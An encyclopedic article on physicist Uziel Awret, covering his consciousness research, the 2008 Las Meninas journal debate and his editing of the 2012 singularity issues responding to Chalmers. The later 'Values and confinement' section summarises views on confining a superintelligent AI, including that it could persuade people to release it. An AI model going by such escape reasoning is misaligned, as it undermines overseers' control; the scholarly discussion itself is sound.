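# Uziel Awret: physicist, consciousness researcher and editor of the singularity debate

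## Awret's education, posts and field

Uziel Awret (1953–2026) was an Israeli-born physicist who turned to the philosophy of consciousness. Readers of the debate on artificial intelligence know Awret mainly as an editor. In 2012 Awret guest-edited a discussion of the singularity, a rapid rise to far greater than human intelligence as machines design better machines. More than twenty authors responded to the Australian philosopher David Chalmers's argument about it, first in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and later in a book. Awret's own writing was about consciousness and includes a 2008 essay on self-representation in Velázquez's painting *Las Meninas* and a theory that consciousness is related to the brain as a space is to its holographic boundary.

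### Career

The fullest account of Awret's life is *Uziel Awret*, a short notice from Closer To Truth, an American television series and website to which he contributed. He studied physics at the Technion in Haifa, biophysics at Georgetown University in Washington, and continental philosophy (the tradition of Husserl, Heidegger and their French successors) at George Mason University in Virginia. He later taught physics at Trinity Washington University. An even shorter biography, in Closer To Truth's *Awret’s Holographic Correspondence Theory of Consciousness*, describes him as a graduate of the Technion and Georgetown. Neither biography names a degree or gives dates for his studies or teaching, so it is unclear whether he held a doctorate, when he moved to the United States, or how long he taught at Trinity.

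The conference programme for Stockholm, the Center for Consciousness Studies' *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2011), lists Awret's affiliation as the "School of Quantum Computation, George Mason University", with an address in Falls Church, Virginia. This may mean a post, a research connection or a course of study. The biographies mention only philosophy at George Mason.

By 2019 Awret's papers carried a different affiliation, the Inspire Institute in Alexandria, Virginia. The same affiliation appears in two later lists of conference speakers from the Center for Consciousness Studies, *The Science of Consciousness* (2024) and *TSC 2025 Presenter Index* (2025). It is not known what the institute was, who else belonged to it or whether it paid anyone. The lists give only its name and town. They include independent researchers and small private ventures as well as universities, so an entry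 is not evidence that the institute had a laboratory or staff.

Awret died in 2026, at 73. That year the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published an issue on "superpsychism" that he had guest-edited. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the creator and host of Closer To Truth, wrote a tribute. PhilPeople's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn* records that Kuhn also wrote "A Landscape of Consciousness", a 142-page review of theories of consciousness published in a biophysics journal in 2024. Closer To Truth calls Awret "widely recognized" for work on the physics of consciousness. The praise may well be deserved, but it comes from people who worked with him.

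### Physicalism and its difficulty

The field Awret joined centres on the old question of how experience fits into a physical world. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, including consciousness, is physical. On this view, a pain is a state or process of the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Physicalism has a good record. Heat turned out to be molecular motion, heredity turned out to work through DNA, and physics does not seem to leave room for a non-physical mind to move matter.

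In each of those successes, scientists specified what something does, such as passing traits from parent to child, and then found the mechanism that does it. The same method can, at least in principle, explain much of the mind, including attention, memory, the control of behaviour and the ability to report one's own states. Chalmers called these the "easy" problems, by which he meant only that we know what a solution would look like. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes are accompanied by experience at all. Someone could know every mechanism behind a person's wincing, withdrawing a hand and saying "that hurts", and still wonder why it feels like anything to be that person.

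A physicalist can reply to this that science is young. The conceivability argument is meant to block that reply by reasoning from what we can coherently conceive to what consciousness is. It centres on the philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of one of us, identical atom for atom and therefore in behaviour and speech, but without any experience. Chalmers gave the argument its best-known defence in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). In its standard form, P stands for the complete physical truth about the world and Q for some truth about experience, for instance that someone is in pain.

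1. We can coherently conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If we can coherently conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The first premise means that no contradiction turns up in the description of zombies, however long and carefully one reasons. It does not require that zombies exist or could exist under our laws of nature. By contrast, the description of a world with all of our physics and no water is contradictory, because someone who knew where every molecule was and how it behaved could work out that the lakes contained water. Defenders of the argument hold that nobody could work out the presence of pain in the same way. The third premise states a consequence of physicalism. If the physical facts are all the facts there are, they determine everything else, and a world with the same physics but no pain is not possible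 in any sense.

The argument is valid, so a physicalist has to reject a premise, and the third is the hardest to reject. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the first. He thought that people who say they can imagine a zombie have not really done so, because they leave out most of what a physical duplicate could do, including being puzzled about consciousness. Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable and attack the second premise. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water that was not H₂O. But Saul Kripke argued in the early 1970s that if water is H₂O, it is necessarily H₂O, so water that was not H₂O was never possible. Perhaps pain is identical to a brain state in the same way, and zombies only seem possible.

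Kripke himself did not think this reply works for pain. When we imagine water that is not H₂O, we are really imagining some other clear liquid that looks and tastes like water, which is possible, and mistakenly calling it water. We cannot make the same mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Chalmers developed this idea into a general defence of the second premise, but the defence has a loophole. Physics describes how an electron attracts, repels and moves, but not any inner nature it may have. If electrons do have an inner nature, and consciousness is made of it, then a being with the same physics as us might lack that nature, but a duplicate of us in every respect would be conscious. This leaves room for panpsychism, the view that something like experience belongs to the basic constituents of matter.

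The conceivability argument leaves three possible responses. One can deny that zombies are conceivable, loosen the link between conceivability and possibility, or make mind, or its raw material, fundamental to physics. Awret examined the third response critically in 2011. His later holographic theory is a version of the second. Closer To Truth classifies it as materialism and describes it as, among other things, a way of protecting physicalism from that argument.

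### The journal and the conferences

Since 1994, two institutions have brought together people who argue about these matters but work in departments that have little contact. One is the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, founded that year. In 1995 it published Chalmers's "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness", which established the term "hard problem" in the literature.

The journal has often published target articles, which other writers comment on and the author usually then answers. Chalmers's 1995 paper drew a large set of commentaries and a long response. In 2006 the journal did the same with a paper by the British philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that a physicalist who takes experience seriously ought to be a panpsychist. Unlike ordinary publication, this format gives a dozen or more critics the same text, so a reader can see which premise each of them rejects, and the author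 cannot choose to answer only the weakest critics. Much depends on who recruits the critics. In a special issue that is the guest editor's job, and Awret did it several times.

The other institution is the conference series that began in Tucson, Arizona, also in 1994, where Chalmers first presented the hard problem to a large audience. It was called "Toward a Science of Consciousness" and later dropped the word "Toward". The Center for Consciousness Studies at the University of Arizona runs it, traditionally in Tucson in even-numbered years and elsewhere in odd ones. In 2011 Chalmers was an associate director of the centre, and the centre thanked the journal for its support.

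The conference is much more permissive than the journal. Its 2011 programme included a keynote by the physicist Roger Penrose, plenary talks by laboratory neuroscientists, and talks on remote viewing and on searching for extraterrestrials by telepathy. The Center for Consciousness Studies' *The Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a field split into two camps. One treats the brain as a complex computer of simple neurons, a view on which AI systems could become conscious. The other takes consciousness to be intrinsic to the universe and connected to the brain through quantum biology. The organisers promised to consider both rigorously, though the same programme had a plenary session on "Prospects for Extraterrestrial Consciousness". A place on such a programme shows that someone took part in the debate, but it is little evidence that their idea was good.

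Awret fits neither camp well. Like the second camp, he looked to quantum physics to explain consciousness, but he wanted the explanation to be about brains and compatible with physicalism.

### Awret's talks

The best source for an early version of that position is the abstract of Awret's talk for the Stockholm conference of May 2011, "On quantum mechanics and panpsychism". He begins it by asking whether the two are compatible. He was listed first in an evening session called "Ontology/Panpsychism", with twenty minutes to speak and five for questions.

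Awret began with panpsychists' main motive, which is to avoid what philosophers call radical emergence. If matter is wholly without experience, then experience has to appear at some level of complexity for no apparent reason. Panpsychists such as Strawson therefore give the "ultimates", the smallest constituents of matter, some intrinsic "proto-consciousness". Awret replied that, under common interpretations of quantum mechanics, it is meaningless to talk about an ultimate's intrinsic properties apart from its physical surroundings. He drew on the contextual interpretation of Itamar Pitowsky, an Israeli philosopher of physics. In general, quantum mechanics does not let us assume that a particle already has a definite value for every quantity and that measurement merely reveals it, regardless of what else is measured alongside. Awret concluded that the ultimates are "intrinsically contextual".

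If the context of electrons matters more than their inner nature, we need to know what makes the brain a special context. Awret suspected top-down processes, in which the organisation of the whole affects its smallest parts, and offered a possible example that combined two ideas. One was the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex that the neuroscientist Christof Koch had proposed as important for consciousness. The other came from research on superconductors, where effects in two-dimensional materials seemed to Awret to produce physical singularities in three dimensions. The abstract does not explain how the two connect. The step from two dimensions to three looks like a first sign of the holographic theory, which also relates a system to a space with one more dimension.

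The last part of the argument is the most speculative. Strawson held that the proto-consciousness of the ultimates is reflexive, somehow directed at itself from the start. Awret proposed asking instead how an ultimate could become reflexive in a highly specialised environment, and suggested that the brain's nested structure might make this possible. An ultimate would have to act on itself without standing in a relation to anything else. Awret could think of only one example, a "self-collapse producing a singularity", presumably like a star collapsing under its own gravity. He concluded that anyone who accepts the contextual interpretation must reject most forms of panpsychism, but can keep a "rather benign" form in which the ultimates have potentialities that cannot be separated from their environment.

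The negative half of this is stronger than the positive half, but a panpsychist can answer it. Contextuality concerns quantities such as position or the direction of spin, whose values vary with a particle's state. Mass and charge do not vary this way, since every electron has the same charge in every experiment. A panpsychist can attach the inner nature to mass and charge, or say that it was never a measurable quantity. As for the positive half, nothing in the abstract suggests that matter in a living brain comes close to forming a singularity, and Awret did not estimate what that would take.

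Awret was also listed as a speaker at Tucson in April 2024 and at Barcelona in July 2025, where he had a place in one of 24 concurrent sessions. The speaker lists don't give titles, so the subjects of both talks are uncertain, though the holographic theory seems most likely. He was certainly in Barcelona, where Kuhn's series, Closer To Truth, filmed interviews on topics from quantum consciousness to AI and life after death. Its *Full Interview* includes Awret among the programme's "new friends", along with the microprocessor pioneer Federico Faggin and the physicist Ivette Fuentes.

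## The 2008 debate on self-representation in Las Meninas

Three years before the Stockholm talk, Awret published "Las Meninas and the Search for Self-Representation" as the lead essay in a 2008 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 15, number 9, pages 7 to 34). In it, he read Velázquez's painting as an allegory of current theories about how a mind represents itself. At least nine commentaries follow the essay, in the journal's usual target-article format.

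### The painting

Diego Velázquez painted *Las Meninas* ("The Maids of Honour") at the Spanish court in 1656, and it now hangs in the Prado in Madrid. The painting is more than three metres high and shows a large, dim room in the palace. The king's small daughter, the Infanta Margarita, stands in the middle with a maid of honour on either side. Two court dwarfs and a drowsy dog are to the right, and two older attendants are in half-shadow behind them. On the left, Velázquez has stepped back from a tall canvas, holding a palette and brush. We see only the back of that canvas, so we do not know what he is painting.

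Two mythological pictures hang high on the far wall. Below them the queen's chamberlain stands in a bright doorway, next to a small mirror that shows the blurred figures of King Philip IV and Queen Mariana. The couple appear nowhere else in the room. Velázquez, the princess and several others are looking out of the picture towards the viewer. The natural explanation is that the king and queen are standing where the viewer is, perhaps posing for the hidden canvas.

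McCann explains in *Margaret McCann on Diego Velazquez's 'Las Meninas'* that the lines of perspective put the viewer opposite the door, so strictly the king and queen are a little to the viewer's left. The mirror might reflect the front of the hidden canvas instead of the king and queen themselves, but that canvas stands at an angle to the back wall, so its reflection ought to look foreshortened.

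### Self-representation and higher-order thoughts

Self-representation is a system's representation of itself or of its own mental states. *Las Meninas* involves several kinds. Velázquez represents himself in the painting. The painting represents itself only if the hidden canvas is *Las Meninas*, as some viewers have supposed. A viewer who thinks "I am looking at a picture" represents her own state of mind. Awret was especially interested in the viewer, in whom he described a "cascade of higher-order representations of the self."

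The phrase comes from theories that the art historian Gregory Minissale (2009) summarises in *Enacting Higher-Order Thoughts*, a response to the issue. According to these theories, a mental state M is conscious because the person has another mental state, M\*, about M. In the higher-order thought theory of the American philosopher David Rosenthal, M\* is an actual thought that one is in state M, occurring at roughly the same time as M. Suppose a woman deep in conversation does not notice an ache in her leg. The ache is M, and it becomes conscious when she has the thought that her leg aches. Such a thought is about the person as well as the state, so in Rosenthal's theory every conscious state involves some self-representation.

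This seems to start a regress, with each thought needing another to make it conscious. Rosenthal answers that M\* can itself be unconscious. It becomes conscious only when the person has a third-order thought about it, which Rosenthal thinks is rare because such thoughts are hard to hold in mind.

Applied to the painting, M is the visitor's visual experience of the room. On Rosenthal's theory, that experience is conscious because she has an unconscious thought, M\*, that she is seeing a room. When she notices Velázquez staring at her, or sees a king and queen in the mirror where she might expect herself, she starts to think about her own looking. She is now conscious of M\* too, which Rosenthal would call introspection. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the painting to explain consciousness in general, because the remarkable effects of *Las Meninas* mostly occur in introspection,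 while Rosenthal's main claim is about ordinary experience, and a visitor looking at a painted bowl of fruit is just as conscious.

Some philosophers think that ordinary experience needs no higher-order thought. In *Consciousness and Inner Awareness*, Farrell and McClelland describe one such view, which they trace to Fred Dretske. It holds that conscious states are simply the states that make us aware of the world. On that view, the visitor's experience was conscious all along, and the painting only gives her an occasion to think about it.

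### The essay's two lines

Awret used the painting to follow two lines of thought. The analytic one includes the philosophers Rosenthal, Robert Van Gulick, Uriah Kriegel and Bruce Mangan, as well as the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás. Much of the philosophers' disagreement is about how M and M\* are related. Rosenthal keeps them distinct. Van Gulick thinks M becomes conscious when it joins a larger, global brain state that includes awareness of M. Kriegel thinks a conscious state represents itself, so M and M\* are the same state.

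Mangan developed William James's idea of a "fringe" of vague feeling around whatever we attend to, and Awret placed the dim pictures on the back wall in this fringe. In Baars's global workspace theory, a content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. According to *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, this gives access to a "self" made up of executive interpreters, located partly in the frontal cortex. Llinás treats the self as something the brain constructs.

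Awret's most specific proposal, as Minissale reports it, is that the whole painting stands for M and the hidden canvas for M\*. The canvas is a representation inside the scene and may depict that same scene.

The continental line of argument starts from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that a perceiver is always a body, visible among the things it sees. He thought that painters who show themselves at work add an outside view of themselves to what they can see. Awret called this "embodied self-representation" and linked it to the physicist John Ziman's "second person view" of reality, in which the encounter between people is basic. He then turned to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who was interested in the viewer's sense of being seen from somewhere in the picture. He ended with Georges Bataille's "sovereignty", which he took to concern losses that are essential to representation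 but that no representation can capture.

The idea that something is missing from *Las Meninas* was already familiar from Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* (1966), which opens with a long description of the painting. Fóti, in *Representation Represented*, explains that Foucault saw it as a representation of representation itself, with a "fatal absence at its core". Everything in the scene seems to depend on two people who appear only as a blurred reflection in a mirror. Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory also has a gap, because the highest thought in any series is unconscious. But this gap can move, since one can have a further thought about the highest one a moment later, whereas Bataille's loss is permanent. The resemblance between the gap and the loss makes it easy to pass from one tradition to the other without showing that they describe the same thing.

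Awret closed by suggesting that a viewer's changing state of mind in front of the painting repeats, in miniature, the history of philosophical ideas about representation, much as some biologists once thought an embryo repeats the evolution of its ancestors. As a claim about real viewers, this seems doubtful, because what people notice depends on what they know. Minissale points out that the pictures on the back wall are peripheral for some viewers but central for others, who recognise the stories of Arachne and Marsyas, mortals who challenged gods to contests of skill. A viewer who has read Foucault may well go through Awret's stages in order, but may have learned them from Foucault.

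### The replies

Gennaro (2008), a higher-order theorist, raised the sharpest objection to the analytic line in *Representation of a representation*. He accepted that the painting involves a representation of a representation, and thought there were two main ways to analyse it as one. But he objected that the hidden canvas (M\*) is part of the whole painting (M), whereas standard higher-order thought theory requires a distinct state. Awret could reply that his proposal fits Kriegel's theory better than Rosenthal's, but M\* would still have to be about M. If Velázquez is painting a portrait of the king and queen, the canvas is about them and not about the scene in the room, and the proposal fails on either theory.

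Baars agreed with Awret that the painting expresses self-consciousness in many ways, but thought the essay left out feeling. He found the picture dark and rather grim, perhaps a meditation on the mortification of the flesh and on human vanity. He pointed to the "self-conscious emotions", such as pride, shame and guilt. Three-year-olds already show pride, older children can feel crushing embarrassment, and clinicians connect shame and constant self-criticism with paranoia and depression. These emotions suggest that people often represent themselves as others see them, which supports the continental half of Awret's essay. They are also compatible with higher-order thought theory, since someone who feels ashamed must represent herself in some way.

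*Painting an experience*, a commentary from the University of Sussex, raises the more basic question of whether a painting can show the experience of seeing a room, a princess or a dog, as well as the things themselves. If dualism is false, experiences are as much a part of nature as canvases and people, so perhaps a painter can paint them. But a naturalistic painting can depict only what is visible, and many things are invisible for reasons unrelated to dualism, such as justice and the number two. On this pessimistic view, Velázquez could paint people having experiences but could not paint the experiences themselves.

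The commentary then casts doubt on the pessimism. Wittgenstein wrote that we see fear alive in a face, and the philosopher John McDowell held that we see another person's pain in their expression and behaviour. Both points are plausible but help little with *Las Meninas*. We can see in the princess's face that she is looking at someone, but not how that person looks to her, which was the original question. Awret's reading still holds if the painting only causes higher-order thoughts in its viewers, without depicting any.

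*Las Meninas and the Illusion of Illusionism*, from the same issue, concerns the popular view that a realistic painting works by giving us the visual experience we would have in front of the real scene. The title suggests that the paper rejects this view. Awret's account depends on the view being at least incomplete, because a viewer completely fooled by the illusion would have no reason to think about pictures or about looking at them.

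In *Representation, rightness and the fringe* (2008), Mangan questions how important representation is to art. He calls it probably the most useful device artists have ever had, but says it does not guarantee success. Some of the cave paintings at Lascaux are masterpieces and others are lifeless, while a Sung vase can succeed without representing anything. Mangan considers aesthetic experience the central problem, and expects the answer to come from studying how the enjoyment of art grows out of normal cognition. If he is right, a theory of self-representation could explain why *Las Meninas* is puzzling without explaining why it is good.

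Amy Ione's commentary, *Las meninas: Examining Velasquez's enigmatic painting* (2008), brings the discussion back to the painting and its history. Ione cites the art historian James Elkins, who thought that writing about the painting had become "monstrous", too large for any one scholar or book to cover. Any philosophical reading therefore selects from a great deal of material. According to an early description in Stratton-Pruitt's *Velázquez’s Las Meninas*, someone added the badge of the Order of Santiago to the chest of Velázquez's figure after his death, on the king's orders, so this detail of the self-representation may not be his own work.

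### Minissale's extension

Minissale thought Awret was right to connect *Las Meninas* with higher-order thoughts but had used too little of the painting. He added the mirror, the doorway, the pictures on the wall and the gazes of the figures. He argued that each frame reminds us that we are looking into a frame ourselves. In his main example, we recognise the king and queen, then notice that we are seeing them in a mirror, which may be reflecting a painting. That leads us to the hidden canvas as the source of the reflection, and then to the king and queen as its models, standing where we stand. At each step we think about our previous thought, and we end up back at our own position in front of the painting.

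The sequence of thoughts depends on two assumptions, that the mirror reflects the canvas and that the couple stand exactly where the viewer does. Minissale adopts them for the sake of argument, but the painting's geometry is evidence against both. A viewer can still have these thoughts even if the assumptions are wrong.

He also tried to answer Gennaro's objection. The hidden canvas is the back of one painting and part of the front of another, so he thought it was a mistake to insist that it must be either inside or outside. He called this "superpositionality" and said that higher-order thoughts can likewise be both distinct from and part of the thoughts they are about. This may describe how looking at the painting feels, but it does not settle the dispute between Rosenthal and his rivals over whether M could occur without M\*. That question remains even if we stop using spatial words like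 "in".

Minissale extended the method to other pictures with frames inside them. In Velázquez's *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, a religious scene appears in a picture or window behind an ordinary kitchen. In Van Eyck's Arnolfini portrait, a mirror reflects people standing in front of the painting. In Magritte's *Not to Be Reproduced*, a man looks into a mirror and sees his own back. Minissale also noted that Edmund Husserl had used Teniers's painting of a picture gallery in much the same way. The examples are good evidence that art often prompts third-order thoughts, which would then be more common than Rosenthal suggested.

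A picture can hardly give a theory of mind more support than that. What viewers think and report is evidence of how often people have certain thoughts, but not of whether such thoughts make experience conscious. The painting also fits too many theories to illustrate any one of them well, since writers have found those of Rosenthal, Kriegel, Foucault and Lacan in it. It can still make an abstract structure easier to grasp. The hidden canvas, for instance, shows how a series of representations can stop without showing everything, much as Rosenthal's series stops at an unconscious thought. But the hard problem remains, because a zombie in front of *Las Meninas* would go through all of Minissale's steps and could write the same essay about them without being conscious.

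### Awret's part in the issue

Awret wrote the lead essay and may also have helped edit the issue, but his editing role is only an inference. In his *Introduction* to the first of the 2012 singularity issues, Awret (2012) recalled collaborating "on another JCS issue with Anthony Freeman" and said he was sorry to see Freeman go. He did not give the earlier issue's subject or date. The University of Arizona (2010) lists Freeman on its conference committee as the journal's representative. Closer To Truth credits Awret with guest-editing several issues but names only those of 2012 and 2026.

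The 2008 issue is the most likely candidate because its commentaries all discuss an essay by Awret. He also thanked Baars and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky in the same acknowledgments, and both had written for that issue. Even if this is the right issue, "collaborated" could mean anything from suggesting the topic to recruiting the commentators.

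## Editing the debate on Chalmers's singularity argument

In 2012 Awret used the target-article format again, this time with an article by Chalmers rather than his own. The project began at a conference in Tucson, where Chalmers gave a keynote called "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" on 15 April 2010. The keynote was on ideas he had developed for the Singularity Summit in New York the year before. Awret recalls that he and Chalmers discussed it at the "End-of-Consciousness" party, which the Center for Consciousness Studies traditionally held to close the conference, and agreed that it would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

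They wanted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists. The article came out later in 2010, and the invited and submitted commentaries filled two issues in 2012. The first (volume 19, numbers 1–2) has thirteen, ranging in length from four pages by the psychologist Susan Blackmore to 44 by the philosopher Barry Dainton. In his introduction, Awret also announces a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom for that issue, but it is not in the contents list from Imprint Academic, the journal's publisher. It presumably moved to the second issue (numbers 7–8), along with papers by Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart that Awret does not mention in the introduction. That would give the second issue thirteen commentaries too, which fits the total of 26 in Chalmers's reply, also titled *The Singularity*.

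Chalmers ended the reply by thanking Awret "for all his work in putting together the special issues". In the introduction, Awret gave a Trinity Washington University email address and thanked the university for its support, which helps to date his time there.

In November 2016 Imprint Academic reissued the exchange as a book, Awret's *The Singularity*. The journalist Bryan Appleyard wrote the preface. According to Stephen Cave's *AI vs IQ*, a review in the *Literary Review*, Appleyard thought that if a singularity came, "nothing merely human" would be worth saying about it, but he still wanted people to think about the idea because of its hold on the imagination today.

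### From AI to AI++

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed us in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt this as an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Awret's summary has ants.)

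1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three waits added together, so it also means within centuries. Many advocates had expected faster progress. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, because he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

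A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. It can be situational, such as a nuclear war, or motivational, such as a decision not to build AI+. Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. Because his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, it is compatible with a singularity never happening. But the conclusion is not trivial, because some obstacles would not count as defeaters. If nothing could be much more intelligent than a human, for instance, the argument would be wrong.

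Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour), and that the emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Consciousness does not matter at this stage, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

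The second premise depends on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. This is awkward for Chalmers, since his best argument for the first premise relies on emulation. He answers that emulated brains on fast hardware would help us find an extendible method, such as a better form of machine learning or artificial evolution.

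The third premise is Good's, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designers.

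Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example only weakly supports the thesis, because the computer Turing designed was not better at design than he was.

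The percentages also assume a single scale of intelligence, which many researchers reject, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't need one. This version requires an ability that amplifies itself, perhaps programming, and another ability that we care about and that increases with the first. Whether an ability increases with programming has to be judged separately for each ability. Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

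### The commentators, step by step

Awret's introduction follows the order of Chalmers's article and places most commentators at the step of the argument they address. This structure suits the argument well, but the commentaries were less orderly than the introduction.

Awret groups the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen under brain emulation, describing them as critics who deny both that the brain is a machine and that we will be able to emulate it. Greenfield thinks the brain does not work by computation, and that replacing neurons with artificial parts is plausible in theory but meaningless in practice. Heylighen thinks a brain cannot be separated from its surroundings. Chalmers replied that constantly adapting neurons need a more detailed simulation, which is a difference of degree, and that engineers could also simulate the surroundings or give the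 AI a robot body. He also complained that neither critic had really engaged with his arguments. Awret may have noticed this too, since he writes only that Heylighen "seems" to reject the two premises.

Shulman and Bostrom examined the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on one of those lucky planets. Our own existence therefore does not show that evolution produces intelligence easily, and artificial evolution might need the same luck. Shulman and Bostrom replied that octopuses evolved a good deal of intelligence separately from us. Our having to exist to ask the question does not explain this. They also considered the "self-indication assumption", which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, and so favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily,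 since there would then be more observers. They concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on a planet like ours is not exceedingly improbable.

Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both answers but, in one of the few concessions in his reply, admitted that enough doubt remained to make the evolutionary argument secondary to emulation.

Chalmers's exchange with the AI researcher Drew McDermott is more combative. Awret classes McDermott as a critic of the second premise who denies that any of the proposed methods is extendible and thinks hardware breakthroughs are too unpredictable to count on. But Chalmers mainly answers his objection to the third premise. McDermott had objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each generation has to exceed the one before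 by at least a fixed amount.

That is correct, but it shifts the disagreement to the proportionality thesis, which McDermott can deny by saying that at some point no machine will be able to build a successor that much better than itself. Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument on this point, but he thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence.

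McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent systems will find new methods. Even if intelligence did level off, he thought speed and numbers might be nearly enough. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. The point about speed is a good reply to anyone who finds a singularity reassuringly remote, but it doesn't address whether machines can keep designing more intelligent machines.

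Awret lists the AI researcher Igor Aleksander under the third premise, for arguing that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. That would directly challenge the proportionality thesis. In his reply, however, Chalmers answers a different objection from Aleksander, that designers would need complete knowledge of themselves to build something more intelligent. Chalmers argues that they could copy a brain first and understand it later. He also regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he suspected his argument largely depended on. Either Awret read too much into Aleksander's paper or Chalmers missed part of its argument. In any case, it is a weakness of the collection that its 28 authors barely discussed the most important assumption.

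A teacher in an audience at Berkeley made a better objection with a parody, which Chalmers reports in his reply. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different.

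### Values and confinement

In the second part of his article, Chalmers considers how to make a good outcome more likely. Constraints can be internal, on an AI's values, or external, on its access to the world. Much depends on whether intelligence affects values. Chalmers leans towards the view, which he traces to David Hume, that it does not, and that a superintelligence could therefore want anything. If Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being would also be moral, an intelligence explosion might make machines more moral as well as more intelligent.

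The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would prevent a singularity, either permanently or until people knew how to bring one about safely. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent system that it could not control. A huge worldwide project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could then leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried.

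Roman Yampolskiy, another AI researcher, analysed how to confine an AI. In the target article Chalmers had recommended developing AI inside a simulated world, while admitting that a leakproof one is impossible or at least pointless. We have to observe the AI to learn anything from it, and once a superintelligence can communicate with us, it can persuade us to let it out. Yampolskiy connected this with a computer security problem from 1973, and thought that we should never release the AI, even if we had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers was unsure, arguing that someone will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually and that it would be better if the first were benign. The economist Robin Hanson preferred ordinary law, with contracts that bind machines to look after the older human generation. Chalmers replied that machines far more powerful than us would have little reason to keep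 such contracts unless they already had suitable values, and this seems decisive.

### Uploading

The last part of the article is about uploading, or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn how each neuron behaves and replace the neurons one at a time. Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

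Chalmers bases his argument about consciousness on gradual uploading. Each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the person behaves the same way throughout. If the finished upload were not conscious, consciousness would have either vanished when a single tiny part was replaced or faded slowly while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that consciousness remains. He therefore expects a good enough upload to be conscious.

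Dennett's commentary, "The Mystery of David Chalmers", sets the singularity aside and uses the replacement argument against Chalmers himself. Chalmers holds that consciousness is a "further fact", one that complete physical knowledge would leave open. Dennett liked the replacement argument and thought it should have led Chalmers to give up this view. Chalmers replied that the argument only puts silicon and neurons on a par, so people will see the same gap between silicon and experience as they see between neurons and experience, if they see one at all.

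Chalmers is right on the logic, but Dennett could press him further. Fading consciousness seems absurd because the person would keep the same beliefs and say the same things as their experience faded. But zombies would also talk as we do, and Chalmers takes them seriously. He answers that fading is strange but not logically impossible, and he needs zombies to be possible only in that weak sense. This returns the two men to the first premise of the conceivability argument, which they had disputed for years. Dennett also offered seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's position, including faith, fame and Freud. Chalmers replied that Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker seem to share his reasons, and that these explanations plainly do not fit them.

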